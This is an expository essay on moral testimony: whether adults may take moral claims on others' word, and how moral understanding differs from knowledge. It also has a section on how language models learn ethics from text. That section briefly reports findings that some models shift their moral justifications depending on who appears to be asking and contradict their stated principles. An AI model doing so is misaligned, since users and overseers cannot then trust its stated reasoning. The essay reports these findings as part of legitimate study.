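# Moral testimony and AI systems that learn ethics from human text

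## What moral testimony is and why trusting it divides philosophers

Moral testimony is the assertion of a moral claim for others to believe on the speaker's word. Children get a great deal of it, and adults still get it from friends, clergy and newspapers. Since around 2000, philosophers have argued over whether an adult who simply accepts moral testimony falls short in some way, even when the speaker is reliable and the claim is true.

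Eleanor has always liked meat, but lately it has struck her that eating it may be morally questionable. She asks a friend whom she knows to be normally reliable rather than thinking the question through herself. The friend says that eating meat is wrong, and Eleanor believes her. *In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa 2012) takes this case from Alison Hills's *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). Hills thinks Eleanor goes wrong by deferring on a moral question. Sliwa agrees that there is something disturbing about Eleanor but denies that this is because the question is a moral one.

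If Eleanor had asked the same friend when the last train leaves, she would have believed the answer and walked to the station. Nobody would think less of her, even though she would have done no more thinking of her own than she did about meat. Fletcher (2016), in *Moral Testimony*, gives an example that includes both kinds of trust. You have tickets to a boxing match but don't know where the stadium is. A friend tells you it is on 21st Street, so you head there. Then she adds that watching boxing is morally wrong, and because she said so, you go back to your hotel. Trusting her about the stadium's location seems ordinary, but trusting her about the morality of watching boxing seems odd.

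### The terms

Testimony, in the philosophical sense, occurs whenever one person tells another something, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* (2006) adds that to take a speaker's word is to grant her authority, to suppose that she is better placed to settle the matter. People depend on testimony for most of their geography and nearly all of their knowledge of how blood circulates. The entry proposes that, under normal conditions, a hearer may correctly accept what a speaker asserts unless the hearer has some special reason to object. A stranger who gives directions to a petrol station, for example, need not explain how he knows the way. The entry leaves moral testimony out of its core cases because moral expertise is itself in doubt.

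In *Moral Testimony*, a survey of the debate, Hills (2013) calls moral testimony *pure* when it comes without reasons. For example, "It is wrong to eat animals" is pure, but adding "because of what they suffer on farms" makes it impure, since the hearer also gets a reason to consider.

The dispute is about relying on other people for moral judgments, not for the facts that bear on them. Hills writes that no one objects to trusting a friend about whether animals can suffer. Fletcher makes the same allowance for capital punishment. A person deciding what to think of it may take someone's word on how painful an execution is, whether the penalty deters crime, and how many prisoners the courts later exonerate, but still has to judge what those facts mean morally.

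Handing it over is *deference*. In Hills's definition, a person defers when she forms and sustains her moral judgement solely on the basis of someone else's. Fletcher points out that hearing a pure verdict is not enough for deference. Say you and a biologist both believe that eating fish is wrong if fish feel pain, and the biologist tells you only that eating fish is wrong. You can infer that fish feel pain and then reach the moral conclusion yourself, using the pure verdict as evidence of a fact instead of deferring to it.

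Fletcher thinks this happens a lot, and that it spoils some of the examples in the literature. Philip Nickel, an early pessimist, described a man whose friend, addicted to heroin and alcohol, asks him for a loan to cover the rent. Unable to decide, the man asks his mother, who says to lend nothing until the friend gets his life together. Nickel meant the case to look troubling, but Fletcher doubts that it does, since the son probably shares his mother's values and can treat her answer as an opinion about whether the money would prolong the addiction. As a clearer example of deference, Fletcher imagines someone who says "my cousin did something immoral" and is then interrupted. The listener believes it, knowing nothing else about the cousin. Fletcher thinks deference this bare is extremely rare.

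Philosophers disagree about whether moral advice is a form of testimony. Hills, as Sliwa quotes her, holds that a person who takes advice subjects it to critical scrutiny and uses it to guide her own reflection, while a person who trusts testimony just believes what she hears. Sliwa argues that scrutiny doesn't separate the two. Her character Susan suspects that her friends are bullying a new girl in class, and asks someone outside the group because she doubts her own impartiality. If Susan then scrutinises the answer, she lets her bias back in. Even factual testimony calls for some scrutiny, since a patient should think twice if a trusted doctor recommends a spoonful of cyanide for a headache. Sliwa concludes that moral advice is moral testimony about what to do.

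She is right that scrutiny comes in degrees, but Hills may not need a sharp line. Hills's complaint is about people who do no thinking of their own about the moral question, and Eleanor is one of them.

### The puzzle of pure moral testimony

Hills turns the unease about Eleanor into a puzzle: how can it be unacceptable, or even peculiar, to trust moral testimony if by trusting it you could gain knowledge? The puzzle rests on three assumptions:

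1. There is such a thing as moral knowledge.
2. A person can gain it by trusting moral testimony.
3. Knowledge is always worth having, or at least it is always acceptable to gain it when the truth in question matters.

Anyone who holds all three and still thinks Eleanor did something wrong has to explain why, and the usual explanations give up or weaken one of the three.

The quickest solution is to deny the first claim. If nobody knows anything about right and wrong, Eleanor's friend had no knowledge to give her. Hills has two replies. The first is that the friend might still give her a true belief, or a better justified one, which would be worth having. The second is that a person who gave up on moral knowledge and justification altogether ought to stop making moral judgements, whereas people who are uneasy about Eleanor want her to make up her own mind. The second reply is stronger because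 it fits what the unease is about.

Other philosophers deny the second assumption. Some hold that nobody knows a moral claim without grasping the reasons for it, and others that reliable moral judges are too hard to find. Hills finds neither argument convincing and disputes the third assumption instead. She argues that what matters in ethics is moral understanding, a grasp of why a moral claim is true. She describes this as a set of abilities to explain the claim and draw conclusions from it. People who are told only the verdict usually don't gain this understanding, so on her view Eleanor may have gained knowledge but passed up the understanding that matters more.

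Sliwa accepts all three assumptions but denies that there is anything to explain. She argues that Eleanor went wrong by taking one friend's word on a controversial question. Thoughtful, well-informed people disagree about whether eating meat is wrong, and a different friend might have led Eleanor to the opposite belief. Similarly, if distinguished experts disagree about whether a painting is a genuine Monet, its owner can't settle the matter by picking one of them, but nobody concludes that testimony about paintings is defective. Sliwa treats a more extreme case differently. Sam sees a child drowning, worries about his expensive suit, and phones a friend to ask what to do. Sliwa finds it bizarre that Sam needs to ask, but she thinks that, given that he does, phoning is the best thing he can do.

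This accounts well for the examples as written. In the story, Eleanor's friend is *normally* reliable, so Eleanor could reasonably doubt her about meat. But the principle Sliwa wants to refute covers sources that the hearer knows to be reliable, and a pessimist can rewrite the story so that the friend is reliable on this question. If Eleanor still seems to have missed something, controversy can't be the whole explanation.

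According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, the two camps are usually called pessimists and optimists. Pessimists hold that there is something problematic about relying on others' say-so in moral matters. Optimists hold that if non-moral testimony is unproblematic, moral testimony is too.

### Knowledge out of reach and knowledge unfit for use

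Pessimists disagree about what the problem is. Fletcher sorts them with a distinction from Robert Hopkins. *Unavailability* pessimists think moral testimony does not make moral knowledge available to the hearer. If they are right, Eleanor does not know that eating meat is wrong, even if it is. *Unusability* pessimists grant that testimony can make such knowledge available but hold that some further norm makes it unacceptable to use. On their view, the friend made knowledge available to Eleanor, but she should not have settled the question by taking it.

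The view that testimony can't give moral knowledge is easy to confuse with unusability, the view that it can but we shouldn't use that knowledge. Curtis, in *Moral Testimony*, a short introduction to the debate, lists Hopkins among those who hold the first view, though Hopkins himself favours unusability. Hopkins makes his fullest case for it in aesthetics, in *How to be a Pessimist about Aesthetic Testimony*. If a friend has recommended many films and you have agreed with her about nearly all of them, ordinary induction lets you know that the next film she praises is good. Someone who still thinks you have no right to call it excellent before you have seen it must therefore be objecting to your use of that knowledge.

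An obvious objection is that belief aims at knowledge, so a rule against accepting available knowledge makes no sense. Hopkins answers that such a rule only restricts belief and never requires anyone to believe without evidence. He adds that experts already follow a rule of this kind. A historian may think a colleague's judgement as good as her own, or better, and still refuse to adopt the colleague's view on a question central to her field until she has worked through the argument herself.

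The example shows that norms of this kind exist, but it doesn't show that morality has one. The historian took on her duty with the job, and she could have chosen a different job. A pessimist about moral testimony needs to show that every adult has a comparable duty and can't give it up.

Hills comes close to asserting that. In a passage Sliwa quotes, she writes that it is unacceptable for a mature adult who can think about moral questions to refuse to do so. She limits this claim to mature adults, and her survey reports wide agreement that children may trust moral testimony, and that perhaps some adults should too, when they have good reason to think their own judgement too biased or flawed. Her example of such an adult comes from Karen Jones. Peter is committed to opposing sexism and can recognise the blatant kind, but he misses subtler cases. Women explain these to him, and Jones thinks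 he should take their word, since he often can't see the point himself.

A pessimist about moral testimony need not condemn Peter. Crisp (2014), in *Moral testimony pessimism*, understands pessimism as the view that relying on moral testimony is *pro tanto* bad, meaning that something about it is regrettable but other considerations can outweigh this. Hills similarly holds that trusting moral testimony is typically less than ideal but not always unacceptable. Sliwa admits that a perfect moral agent would never need testimony, but thinks it would be silly for the rest of us to imitate one. A moderate pessimist and an optimist may therefore give Peter the same advice, while disagreeing about whether he loses anything by deferring that he would not lose by trusting a timetable.

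### A learner that has met morality only in words

A language model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, often billions. Given some text, it assigns a probability to each possible next piece, which is a word or part of a word. Developers first set the values by *pretraining*, in which they run the model over a training corpus, a huge body of text from web pages, books and other sources. At each point, an algorithm compares the model's prediction with the piece that actually follows, then adjusts the values to make that piece slightly more probable. The model is trained on moral claims in the same way as on all other text. The corpus includes sermons, advice columns, philosophy papers and abuse, and the prediction task itself does not mark any of their claims as true or false.

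After pretraining, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers change that in *post-training*. They may train the model on example answers, have people pick the better of two answers, or use another model to evaluate answers against written principles. Further training then makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. This stage shapes much of what users see as the model's moral outlook, such as a refusal to help with fraud or a careful reply about eating meat.

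Eleanor could have thought about animals for herself instead of relying on her friend's word, and she knows from her own life what pain is. A model trained only on text and feedback has no such independent experience of the things moral claims are about. If pessimists are right that being told a verdict doesn't give someone moral understanding, a model trained only on verdicts would seem to lack it. However, the training text also contains reasons, so pure moral testimony is only part of what the model learns from. It is also unsettled whether a model believes or trusts anything, which matters because deference, as Hills defines it, requires a judgement that rests on someone else's.

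Experiments provide some evidence on this question but do not settle it. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews work in which researchers used a simple linear method to identify broad moral categories in a model's internal activity. According to the review, such results suggest that statistical learning can produce moral abstractions without explicit moral supervision. It also lists contrary findings, including that some models give verdicts on concrete cases that conflict with their stated principles, and that some change their justifications depending on who appears to be asking. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) objects to the common inference from good performance to understanding. It argues that competence often explains success in people, but that a model's successful answers in moral scenarios do not show that the model understands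 them.

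## Whether moral knowledge can be gained by taking someone's word

If eating meat is wrong and Eleanor's friend knows it, then Eleanor has picked up a true belief from someone who knows. If the belief were about a train time, that would normally be enough for her to know it too. Pessimists who think she doesn't know that eating meat is wrong have to explain what prevents her from knowing it.

### Whether there is anything to pass on

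Perhaps the friend had no knowledge to give because nobody has any. Hills answered that someone who believed this should stop making moral judgements, not make up her own mind. A subtler version of the thought draws on *non-cognitivism*, the view that moral judgements express attitudes, such as disapproval, instead of beliefs that could be true or false. In the simplest form of the view, emotivism, a person who says "eating meat is wrong" is voicing her dislike of it. Eleanor could then learn how her friend feels about eating meat, but not that it is wrong, just as you can't come to know that olives are horrid by being told so.

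Sliwa grants that emotivism easily explains why moral testimony seems different, but she finds it implausible because it can't account for moral disagreement. If Eleanor's friend voices disapproval of meat and the butcher voices approval, neither has said anything that the other denies, yet they plainly disagree. Later non-cognitivists make room for disagreement but lose the easy explanation by doing so. Allan Gibbard, for example, thinks that moral judgements express acceptance of norms, and he allows that another person's finding a norm credible can count in favour of accepting it yourself. Hills similarly holds that anyone who denies independent moral facts but still speaks of moral truth and moral knowledge has to explain why one person couldn't pass that knowledge to another. The crudest form of non-cognitivism therefore helps the pessimist most, but it is also the hardest to defend.

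Other pessimists accept that there is moral knowledge but doubt that you can gain it by taking someone's word. One reason might be that moral knowledge is know-how, like knowing how to ride a bike, which is hard to learn from a description. Hills agrees that acting well takes some know-how, such as knowing how to be kind without being patronising. But people also know *that* they should be kind and not patronising, and a friend could tell them that. Another reason might be that you can't understand a moral claim, and so can't know it, unless you have access to the reasons it is true. Hills finds this very implausible, since you can understand someone who says "that remark was unkind" without knowing what was unkind about it.

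### Disagreement and the missing check

The more serious doubts are about the speaker. Thoughtful people disagree about many moral questions, so why should Eleanor think the friend she happened to ask is right? Sarah McGrath has argued that such disagreement should also shake our confidence in ourselves. Sherman (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, challenges this view, which he says would mean he couldn't regard his own moral judgement as any more credible than other people's. But if Eleanor can't regard her own judgement as more credible than her friend's, disagreement gives her no reason to work out the answer herself. As Hills points out, worries about the reliability of moral judgement apply to one's own judgement too.

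McGrath has another argument, about how anyone could identify a moral expert. It helps to compare a moral adviser with a weather forecaster:

1. To learn the answer to a hard moral question from someone, you need a reason to think that she judges such questions well.
2. The obvious evidence is her record, that is, how often her past answers were correct.
3. To score that record, you need some way of finding out the truth that doesn't depend on the skill you are testing. With a forecaster you have one. If she predicts rain on Tuesday, you look out of the window on Tuesday.
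4. With a moral adviser you have no window to look out of. You can score her answers only by thinking through the moral questions yourself.
5. Your score therefore tells you how often she agrees with you, not how often she is right.
6. So even if there are moral experts, clear evidence of who they are is hard to come by.

How often you and an adviser agree on moral questions doesn't show which of you should defer to the other. Suppose you get 90% of yes-or-no moral questions right, she gets 70% right, and your mistakes are unrelated to hers. You will agree whenever you are both right (0.9 × 0.7) or both wrong (0.1 × 0.3), which comes to 66% of the time. The rate is the same if she gets 90% right and you get 70%. A third judge would help if all three of you made your mistakes independently, but people who grew up in the same culture tend to make the same mistakes.

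McGrath proposes identifying experts by checking people's answers to controversial questions. Sliwa objects that this is a poor test for any kind of expert, since we don't choose a doctor by asking her for the cure for cancer. If we could check who was right, the question wouldn't be controversial. McGrath could use easier questions instead, but a good score would then show only that the adviser can answer easy questions.

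Sliwa's better reply is that Eleanor can't check her own moral conclusions against the facts either, so the missing check would discredit her judgement as much as her friend's. It therefore can't explain why she ought to rely on herself instead of her friend. This reply counts against anyone who wants Eleanor to think for herself, but it doesn't show that she gains knowledge from her friend. A sceptic could accept it and conclude that neither of them knows anything about the ethics of meat.

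Sliwa answers the sceptic by comparing ethics with eyesight and mathematics. You can't assess how well a witness sees without relying on your own senses, or assess a mathematician without relying on mathematical reasoning, yours or that of someone you trust. Yet nobody concludes that we should stop believing them. The comparison is imperfect, because people who look at the same street or work through the same proof usually end up agreeing, while people who think about whether it is wrong to eat meat often don't. This agreement may be why we are comfortable trusting witnesses without an independent check. People agree about ethics too, but mostly on questions so easy that adults rarely need to ask them.

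Sliwa concludes that the hearer needs, at most, a reason to believe that the speaker is reliable on the question at hand. You might have seen her judge well before, or know that she has thought about the issue. Someone you trust might have recommended her, or she might have given sensible answers to related questions. Hills agrees that the speaker only needs to be right about this question, not about everything. Some of the evidence doesn't depend on your own moral judgement. Susan, for example, asked someone outside her group whether her friends' pranks on the new girl were bullying. She could know that this person had no friends to protect without knowing the answer to her question.

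### McGrath's puzzle for moral realism

In *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011), McGrath used the unease about moral experts to raise a problem for *moral realism*, the view that there are moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* illustrates the problem with two cases. Luc believes Sarah, whom he regards as an expert on geography, when she tells him that Tartu is in Estonia. John believes Stephanie, whom he regards as an expert on morality, when she tells him that eating meat is permissible. If moral realism is true, there should be moral experts, just as there are geography experts, and deferring to them shouldn't seem suspicious. But John's deference does seem suspicious, while Luc's doesn't, so moral realism appears to be false.

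McGrath says her main aim is to show how formidable the puzzle is, and she doesn't claim to have refuted realism. She surveys several replies and endorses one as the most promising. Her earlier argument offers realists a partial answer, since moral experts might exist even if the rest of us can't identify them. According to Sliwa, McGrath in 2009 used this difficulty in identifying experts to explain why moral testimony differs from other testimony, but by 2011 she thought it was only part of the explanation.

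The puzzle also applies well beyond moral realism. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* extends it to Christine Korsgaard, who denies that moral facts are independent of us but argues that anyone who acts is committed to Kant's categorical imperative. On her account, violating it is wrong from everyone's point of view, so she too has to explain why John shouldn't ask someone who knows. The same goes for any theory on which the answer to a moral question doesn't depend on whom you ask. Only views such as emotivism and relativism avoid the puzzle, and it supports them only if the unease about John is really a response to moral deference.

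McGrath's early papers can be used as a case against moral testimony, but she later took a more favorable view of deference. ACLS (2014), a federation of American scholarly societies, lists a project in which she defends deference to others as a source of moral knowledge. *Moral Knowledge* (Phillips 2020), a review of her 2019 book of the same name, quotes her working hypothesis that we can acquire moral knowledge in any of the ways we acquire ordinary empirical knowledge.

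### Why the usual examples look bad

Sliwa thinks that philosophers have blamed testimony for faults that lie elsewhere, and she names three of them: ignorance, controversy and ulterior motives.

Sam, who phones a friend to ask whether a drowning child matters more than his suit, doesn't know something that anyone should know. His ignorance is what alarms us, and he phones to fix it. Sliwa compares people like Sam to someone with severe colour blindness, who can safely ask almost anyone about colours because almost anyone sees them better. Ignorance of non-moral facts can look just as bad. Her character Mark, a sexist, has met plenty of clever women but is still unsure whether women are less intelligent than men. He asks a male friend, who tells him that they aren't, and Mark believes him. Mark shouldn't have needed to ask, but nobody would take his case to show that testimony about intelligence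 is defective.

Eleanor's question is hard, so she need not be ashamed of not knowing the answer. Sliwa attributes the problem in her case to the controversy around the question, as with the disputed Monet. Sliwa applies the same reasoning to whole moral theories. If someone came to believe consequentialism, the view that acts should be judged only by their results, because a friend said it was true, the belief would not be justified.

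People can also seek moral advice for the wrong reasons. Sliwa describes a woman who takes every hard moral decision to her mother and then blames her mother when things go badly. She wants someone to take responsibility rather than to inform her. Eleanor would look worse if she were a teenager desperate to fit in, because she would then care what her friends think about eating meat and not whether it is wrong. The same problem arises outside morality, as when John, who works in a laboratory, is so afraid of mistakes that he lets a lab partner interpret all the data and blames his partner for any errors.

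*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* challenges the appeal to controversy with the case of Dave, who takes Dana's word for it that torturing babies is wrong. Few claims are less controversial, yet we want to ask Dave why he didn't already know this. Sliwa can answer that Dave's problem, like Sam's, is ignorance. Her diagnoses would then cover both very easy and very hard questions.

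A question somewhere in between is a better test. Sliwa gives the example of Tom and Sara, a couple planning their wedding. Sara's parents have offered to pay less than half the cost, and the couple wonder whether it would be fair to ask Tom's richer parents for more. They ask a friend whose judgement they trust. There seems to be nothing wrong with that, which is a problem for the view that moral deference is suspect in itself.

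A pessimist can reply that Tom and Sara have a special reason to ask someone else, since they stand to gain from one of the answers. McGrath limits her own claim to cases without such differences, where the speaker has no better grasp of the facts and is no less biased, tired or drunk than the hearer. But someone who matches you in all those respects seems to be your *epistemic peer*, meaning your equal in judging the question. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* traces the suspicion to the oddness of giving up your own judgement for that of someone no better placed to judge. If that is right, a person with good reason to think others are better placed should be free to trust them.

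### Peter and the women in his house

Karen Jones gives the example of Peter, who would not take other people's word on a moral question. As Wiland (1999) retells the story, Peter had lived for two years in a cooperative house that accepted new members only by unanimous vote. Several times, women in the house vetoed male applicants they thought were sexist. Peter often couldn't see why, and it seemed irresponsible to him to take the women's word. He came to think the vetoes were making the decisions unjust, and he decided to leave. In Jones's view, if he had believed the women, he would have gained moral knowledge from them.

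Wiland doubts that the knowledge would have been moral. Peter might have accepted only that an applicant treated women differently from men, then drawn the moral conclusion from his own principle that such treatment is generally wrong. Jones (1999) replies that almost all our norms of interaction vary with gender, so Peter couldn't get from "he treats women differently" to "he is sexist" by a general rule. Distinguishing sexist treatment from merely different treatment takes moral judgement, which Peter did not have enough of.

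Wiland also doubts that believing the women would have changed what Peter did, since he might have preferred a house run by majority vote anyway. Jones answers that, in the case as she meant it, Peter left because he wanted no part in unjust decisions. If he had believed the women, he wouldn't have thought the decisions unjust and would have stayed.

It matters for McGrath's argument that Peter could sometimes see that a remark was sexist once someone had explained it to him. This gives him better evidence than a rate of agreement would. If he often starts out disagreeing with the women but accepts their view when he can follow the explanation, and they rarely come to accept his, he has evidence that they are better at recognising sexism than he is, including in cases where he can't follow them. He still has to use his own moral judgement to recognise a good explanation, so the method wouldn't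 help someone with no moral sense at all, but he doesn't need to be able to find the answer alone.

Sliwa thinks that seeing sexism or unfairness partly takes practice, like reading X-rays, and that people's lives give them different amounts of it. She warns that nobody becomes a good judge of sexism just by being a woman. Chamberlain (2024), in *Moral testimony and epistemic privilege*, goes further, arguing that even philosophers, whose work is supposed to be critical, should defer to marginalised people's pure moral testimony about their own experiences. On this view, philosophers who want to address such questions properly must keep talking with the people concerned and start from trust.

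### What a learner needs

McShane (2019), in *Against epistemic pessimism about moral testimony*, defends the optimist's position in general terms. Her *No Difference Thesis* is that moral and non-moral testimony do not differ in principle in how they transmit warrant, the support a belief needs to count as knowledge. She argues that all the major reductionist and non-reductionist theories of testimony support this thesis. Reductionists say that a hearer needs positive reasons to trust a speaker, drawn from sources such as observation and memory, while non-reductionists say that a hearer without a reason for doubt may trust the speaker. McShane also rejects five attempts to undermine the thesis.

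The thesis is about the rules for trusting testimony, though, and the same rules can give different results for different claims. If default trust lapses when there is reason for doubt, it will lapse more often for claims about whether eating meat is wrong than for directions to a petrol station. The thesis also does not answer Hills's objection, which was not that Eleanor lacks knowledge.

Even if the default no longer holds, the learner needs only what Sliwa asked for, some reason to think the source reliable on the question at hand. A system's training corpus contains the kind of evidence people use to judge reliability, including what many writers concluded, how they argued, and who praised or condemned their judgement. A model might come to represent some kinds of author as more reliable than others, since that would help it predict how people write about them. But pretraining teaches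 the model to predict an unreliable author's text as closely as a reliable one's, so the model could represent the difference without trusting one author over the other. Moreover, most of the corpus's evidence about who judges well is itself testimony. If Sliwa is right, that alone needn't disqualify the model, because people too can check moral judgement only against other moral judgement.

Someone who says that a model *knows* that lying to a patient is wrong assumes more than that the model had good sources. On the usual view, knowledge requires a belief that is true, and not true by luck. So the speaker assumes that there is a moral truth here, which emotivists deny, that something in the model counts as a belief and isn't merely a tendency to produce the sentence, and that training connected this belief to the truth in the right way. Some philosophers would accept that connection if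 training reliably led to true moral claims, while others would require the model to have its own reason to trust its sources.

Many people who say a model knows right from wrong probably mean only that it usually gives the right answers. That can be true whether or not the model has beliefs, but somebody still has to decide which answers are right, and that person is in the same position as anyone choosing a moral adviser.

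## Moral understanding and why a bare verdict does not supply it

Suppose Eleanor's friend was reliable after all, so that Eleanor now knows that eating meat is wrong. Many pessimists still think she lacks something. Philip Nickel made an early case for this in *Moral Testimony and its Authority* (2001), starting from what people do instead of what they believe:

1. An action is morally good only if the person acts because she recognises the moral reasons that bear on it.
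2. Morality therefore requires people to act from an understanding of moral claims.
3. Nobody can act from an understanding she doesn't have, so morality also requires people to understand the moral claims that are relevant to what they do.
4. A person who relies on someone else's moral testimony sometimes lacks this understanding.
5. So there are moral limits on relying on moral testimony.

Bare verdicts are the clearest case of the failure in step 4. If Eleanor turns down a steak only because her friend said that eating meat is wrong, she may suppose there is some reason not to eat it, but she doesn't know what it is. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* mentions a Kantian version of the worry, which is that someone who does a thing simply because another person told her to is not doing it because it is her duty.

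The weakest step is from 1 to 2. You could agree that the best actions come from recognising the reasons for them, but deny that people break a moral requirement whenever they act without recognising those reasons. A man who repays a loan only because his mother said he should has still repaid it, even if the act has less moral worth. The conclusion is also modest, because Nickel says only that people who rely on testimony *sometimes* lack understanding.

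Morality could require understanding without requiring Eleanor to ignore her friend. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013), a blog post, grants that testimony gives knowledge at best, but questions whether people would understand any more by disregarding reliable testimony. Eleanor can believe her friend first and work out the reasons later. Nickel's requirement would then be a reason to keep thinking after hearing the verdict.

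### Six abilities and a broken promise

Nickel's argument depends on what understanding is, and Hills has the most developed account. Suppose a moral claim p is true because of q. On her account, to understand why p is true, you must correctly judge both that p is true and that q is the reason, and you must have six abilities, which she first listed in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology*.

A broken promise shows what these abilities involve. Nadia promises to drive her neighbour Leo to hospital on Friday, so he turns down a lift from his sister. On Friday Nadia decides she would rather stay in bed, and Leo misses his appointment. Here p is "it was wrong of Nadia to stay in bed", and q is "Leo was relying on her promise and she had no good excuse".

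A week later Nadia makes the same promise. This time Leo phones the night before to say that his sister will take him, so Nadia doesn't need to come, and she stays in bed again. She did nothing wrong this time (p′), because Leo had released her from the promise (q′).

If Ben understands why it was wrong of Nadia to let Leo miss his appointment, then in the right circumstances he can do all of the following:

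1. *Follow someone else's explanation of why p.* When Leo's sister says that Leo turned down her lift because Nadia had given her word, Ben sees how that counts against Nadia.
2. *Explain why p in his own words.* He might say that you can't let someone plan his day around you and then drop him because you're sleepy.
3. *Conclude that p, or that probably p, from q.* If he hears only that Leo was relying on Nadia and that she had no good excuse, he can tell that she acted wrongly.
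4. *Conclude that p′, or that probably p′, from q′.* When he hears about Leo's phone call, he can tell that Nadia did nothing wrong by staying in bed that week.
5. *Give the right explanation, q, when he learns that p.* If someone tells him that Nadia acted wrongly, he picks out Leo's reliance on her, and not her laziness, as the reason.
6. *Give the right explanation, q′, when he learns that p′.* If someone tells him that Nadia did nothing wrong the following week, he points to the phone call. He doesn't say it was fine because Leo got to hospital anyway, since she would have been wrong to abandon him even if a stranger had happened to give him a lift.

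*Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* (Sliwa 2017) quotes a passage in which Hills calls each of these abilities necessary. Hills suspects that together they are also sufficient, as long as p is true and q really is the reason, but she is open to adding others.

### Why she compares understanding to know-how

Hills thinks moral *understanding* resembles know-how because it essentially involves abilities, though she denies that all moral knowledge is know-how. You can believe everything a swimming teacher tells you about how to kick and still sink. You learn to swim by getting into the water, and Hills thinks people likewise develop moral understanding through practice.

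The promise example shows why telling people more may not be enough. Suppose Ben can't see why the phone call matters, so a friend gives him a rule: a promise no longer binds you once the other person lets you off. Ben now gets that case right, but his rule would give the wrong answer if Leo had let Nadia off only because she lied that her car had broken down. The friend adds an exception for lies, and the rule still fails when Leo says "don't worry, I'll manage" in a voice that makes it obvious he won't. The friend could keep adding exceptions, but at some point Ben has to see for himself what it takes to let someone off a promise. He might learn this by judging many cases, getting some wrong and trying again.

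Some philosophers hold that know-how is a kind of propositional knowledge, which is knowledge *that* something is so. If they are right, comparing moral understanding to know-how doesn't show that understanding is different from knowledge. Hills replies that even these philosophers accept that know-how is hard to pass on by testimony. She cares whether understanding differs from ordinary knowledge in ways that affect how far we should trust testimony. She also claims only that testimony doesn't *usually* transmit understanding.

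### Knowing why and still being unable to go on

Suppose a reliable friend tells Ben only that it was wrong of Nadia to stay in bed when Leo missed his appointment. If testimony can give moral knowledge, Ben now knows that it was wrong. He still can't say why unless he works that out himself.

The friend then adds that Leo was relying on Nadia's promise and that she had no good excuse. Ben now seems to know why it was wrong too, since he can answer the question correctly. But when he hears that Nadia made the same promise the following week and stayed in bed again, he can't tell whether the phone call changes anything, so he lacks the fourth ability. If the friend says that Nadia did nothing wrong this time, Ben can't explain why, so he also lacks the sixth. Hills concludes from cases like this that a person can know why an act is wrong without understanding why.

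Robert Howell objects that knowing why takes abilities too. If Ben merely repeats "because Leo was relying on her" without any idea why reliance matters, perhaps he doesn't know why Nadia was wrong. Hills can reply that if knowing why takes fewer abilities than understanding, Ben can still have one without the other, and if it takes just as many, it is doubtful that the friend could give Ben knowledge of why by telling him. Kunihisa Morita, who also thinks that understanding why is more than knowledge, discusses a similar objection from Sullivan, that people must use the abilities Hills describes to know propositions at all. Morita answers that understanding why is a matter of acquiring the abilities, not just using them.

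### Sliwa's case that understanding is knowledge

Sliwa thinks Hills has no need to posit a state of moral understanding separate from moral knowledge. She distinguishes moral understanding as a general capacity, like colour vision, from a particular achievement of that capacity, such as understanding why it was wrong of Nadia to stay in bed, which is like seeing that an apple is red. She argues that the capacity is the ability to acquire moral knowledge, whether by reasoning, perception, emotion, imagination or testimony. On her account, the achievement consists of knowledge, so you understand why an act is wrong if and only if you know enough about why it is wrong.

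Sliwa measures how much someone knows by the possibilities they can tell apart and rule out. In an example from Hills, Mary tells Eleanor that eating meat is wrong because modern farming is cruel. Mary has read a lot about farms, so she can distinguish crowded stalls from bad feed and from terror on the way to slaughter, and she knows which of these actually happen. Eleanor knows only that farming is cruel in some way. Hills points out that Eleanor couldn't say what follows for fish, or for animals kept in better conditions, and takes this to show that she doesn't understand why eating meat is wrong. Sliwa agrees, but thinks Eleanor can't answer because she doesn't know enough about farming.

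Sliwa argues that how much is enough for moral understanding depends on the context, as it does with the word "empty". A drawer with nothing in it is empty when you need somewhere to put your socks, but not when you compare it with a vacuum chamber. This explains why we can say that Eleanor knows why eating meat is wrong but doesn't understand why, because comparing her with Mary raises the standard. Amber Riaz, who also treats moral understanding as a kind of knowledge, similarly lets the standard vary with context. In a discussion of moral philosophy, she argues, Mr Knightley in Jane Austen's *Emma* would need to know why the facts he points to make Emma's action wrong.

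Ben is harder for Sliwa to explain than Eleanor, because he knows the ordinary facts about the promise, the bed and the phone call. Sliwa would have to say that he lacks the moral knowledge that the person you made a promise to can release you from it. She could say something similar about every case he gets wrong, which makes her view difficult to refute with examples. But if no list of such pieces of knowledge is ever complete, Ben needs a way of working out the next one, and Hills would call that an ability. The general capacity Sliwa describes is an ability too, so she and Hills disagree less about what Ben needs than about whether his failures constitute a lack of understanding or merely result from missing knowledge.

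Hills and Sliwa also disagree about whether you can gain moral understanding by luck. Hills imagines a class whose history textbooks are all wildly inaccurate except one, which you happen to get. You read in it that Stalin was responsible for millions of deaths and conclude that he was evil. Hills thinks you don't know why he was evil, because you could so easily have had one of the other books, but that you do understand why. Sliwa compares this with someone who looks at an apple-shaped box, believes that there is an apple in front of her, and is right only because a real apple is hidden inside. She used her eyesight and formed a true belief, but she didn't see an apple. Sliwa thinks that you have likewise shown a capacity for moral understanding without achieving it in this case.

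Sliwa adds that it sounds contradictory to say that Jane understands why she ought to give to charity but doesn't know why. Hills has called such sentences merely unusual, but Sliwa replies that a sentence can be unusual without sounding odd, such as one about the queen wearing a hat made of pickles. She also cites experiments by Wilkenfeld, Plunkett and Lombrozo, who found no evidence that people attribute understanding more readily than knowledge when luck is involved. Sliwa has the stronger argument here, but it doesn't help Eleanor, because knowledge might be necessary for understanding without being enough for it.

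In another of Sliwa's cases, Samir has a bad feeling about his best friend's new boyfriend and can't decide whether to say so. He sees that speaking up might protect his friend but might also hurt him and damage the friendship, and he doesn't know how to weigh these things. Someone he trusts tells him that the reasons for honesty are stronger, especially his friend's well-being. Sliwa thinks Samir now understands why he should tell the truth, even though he relied on someone else for the moral inference.

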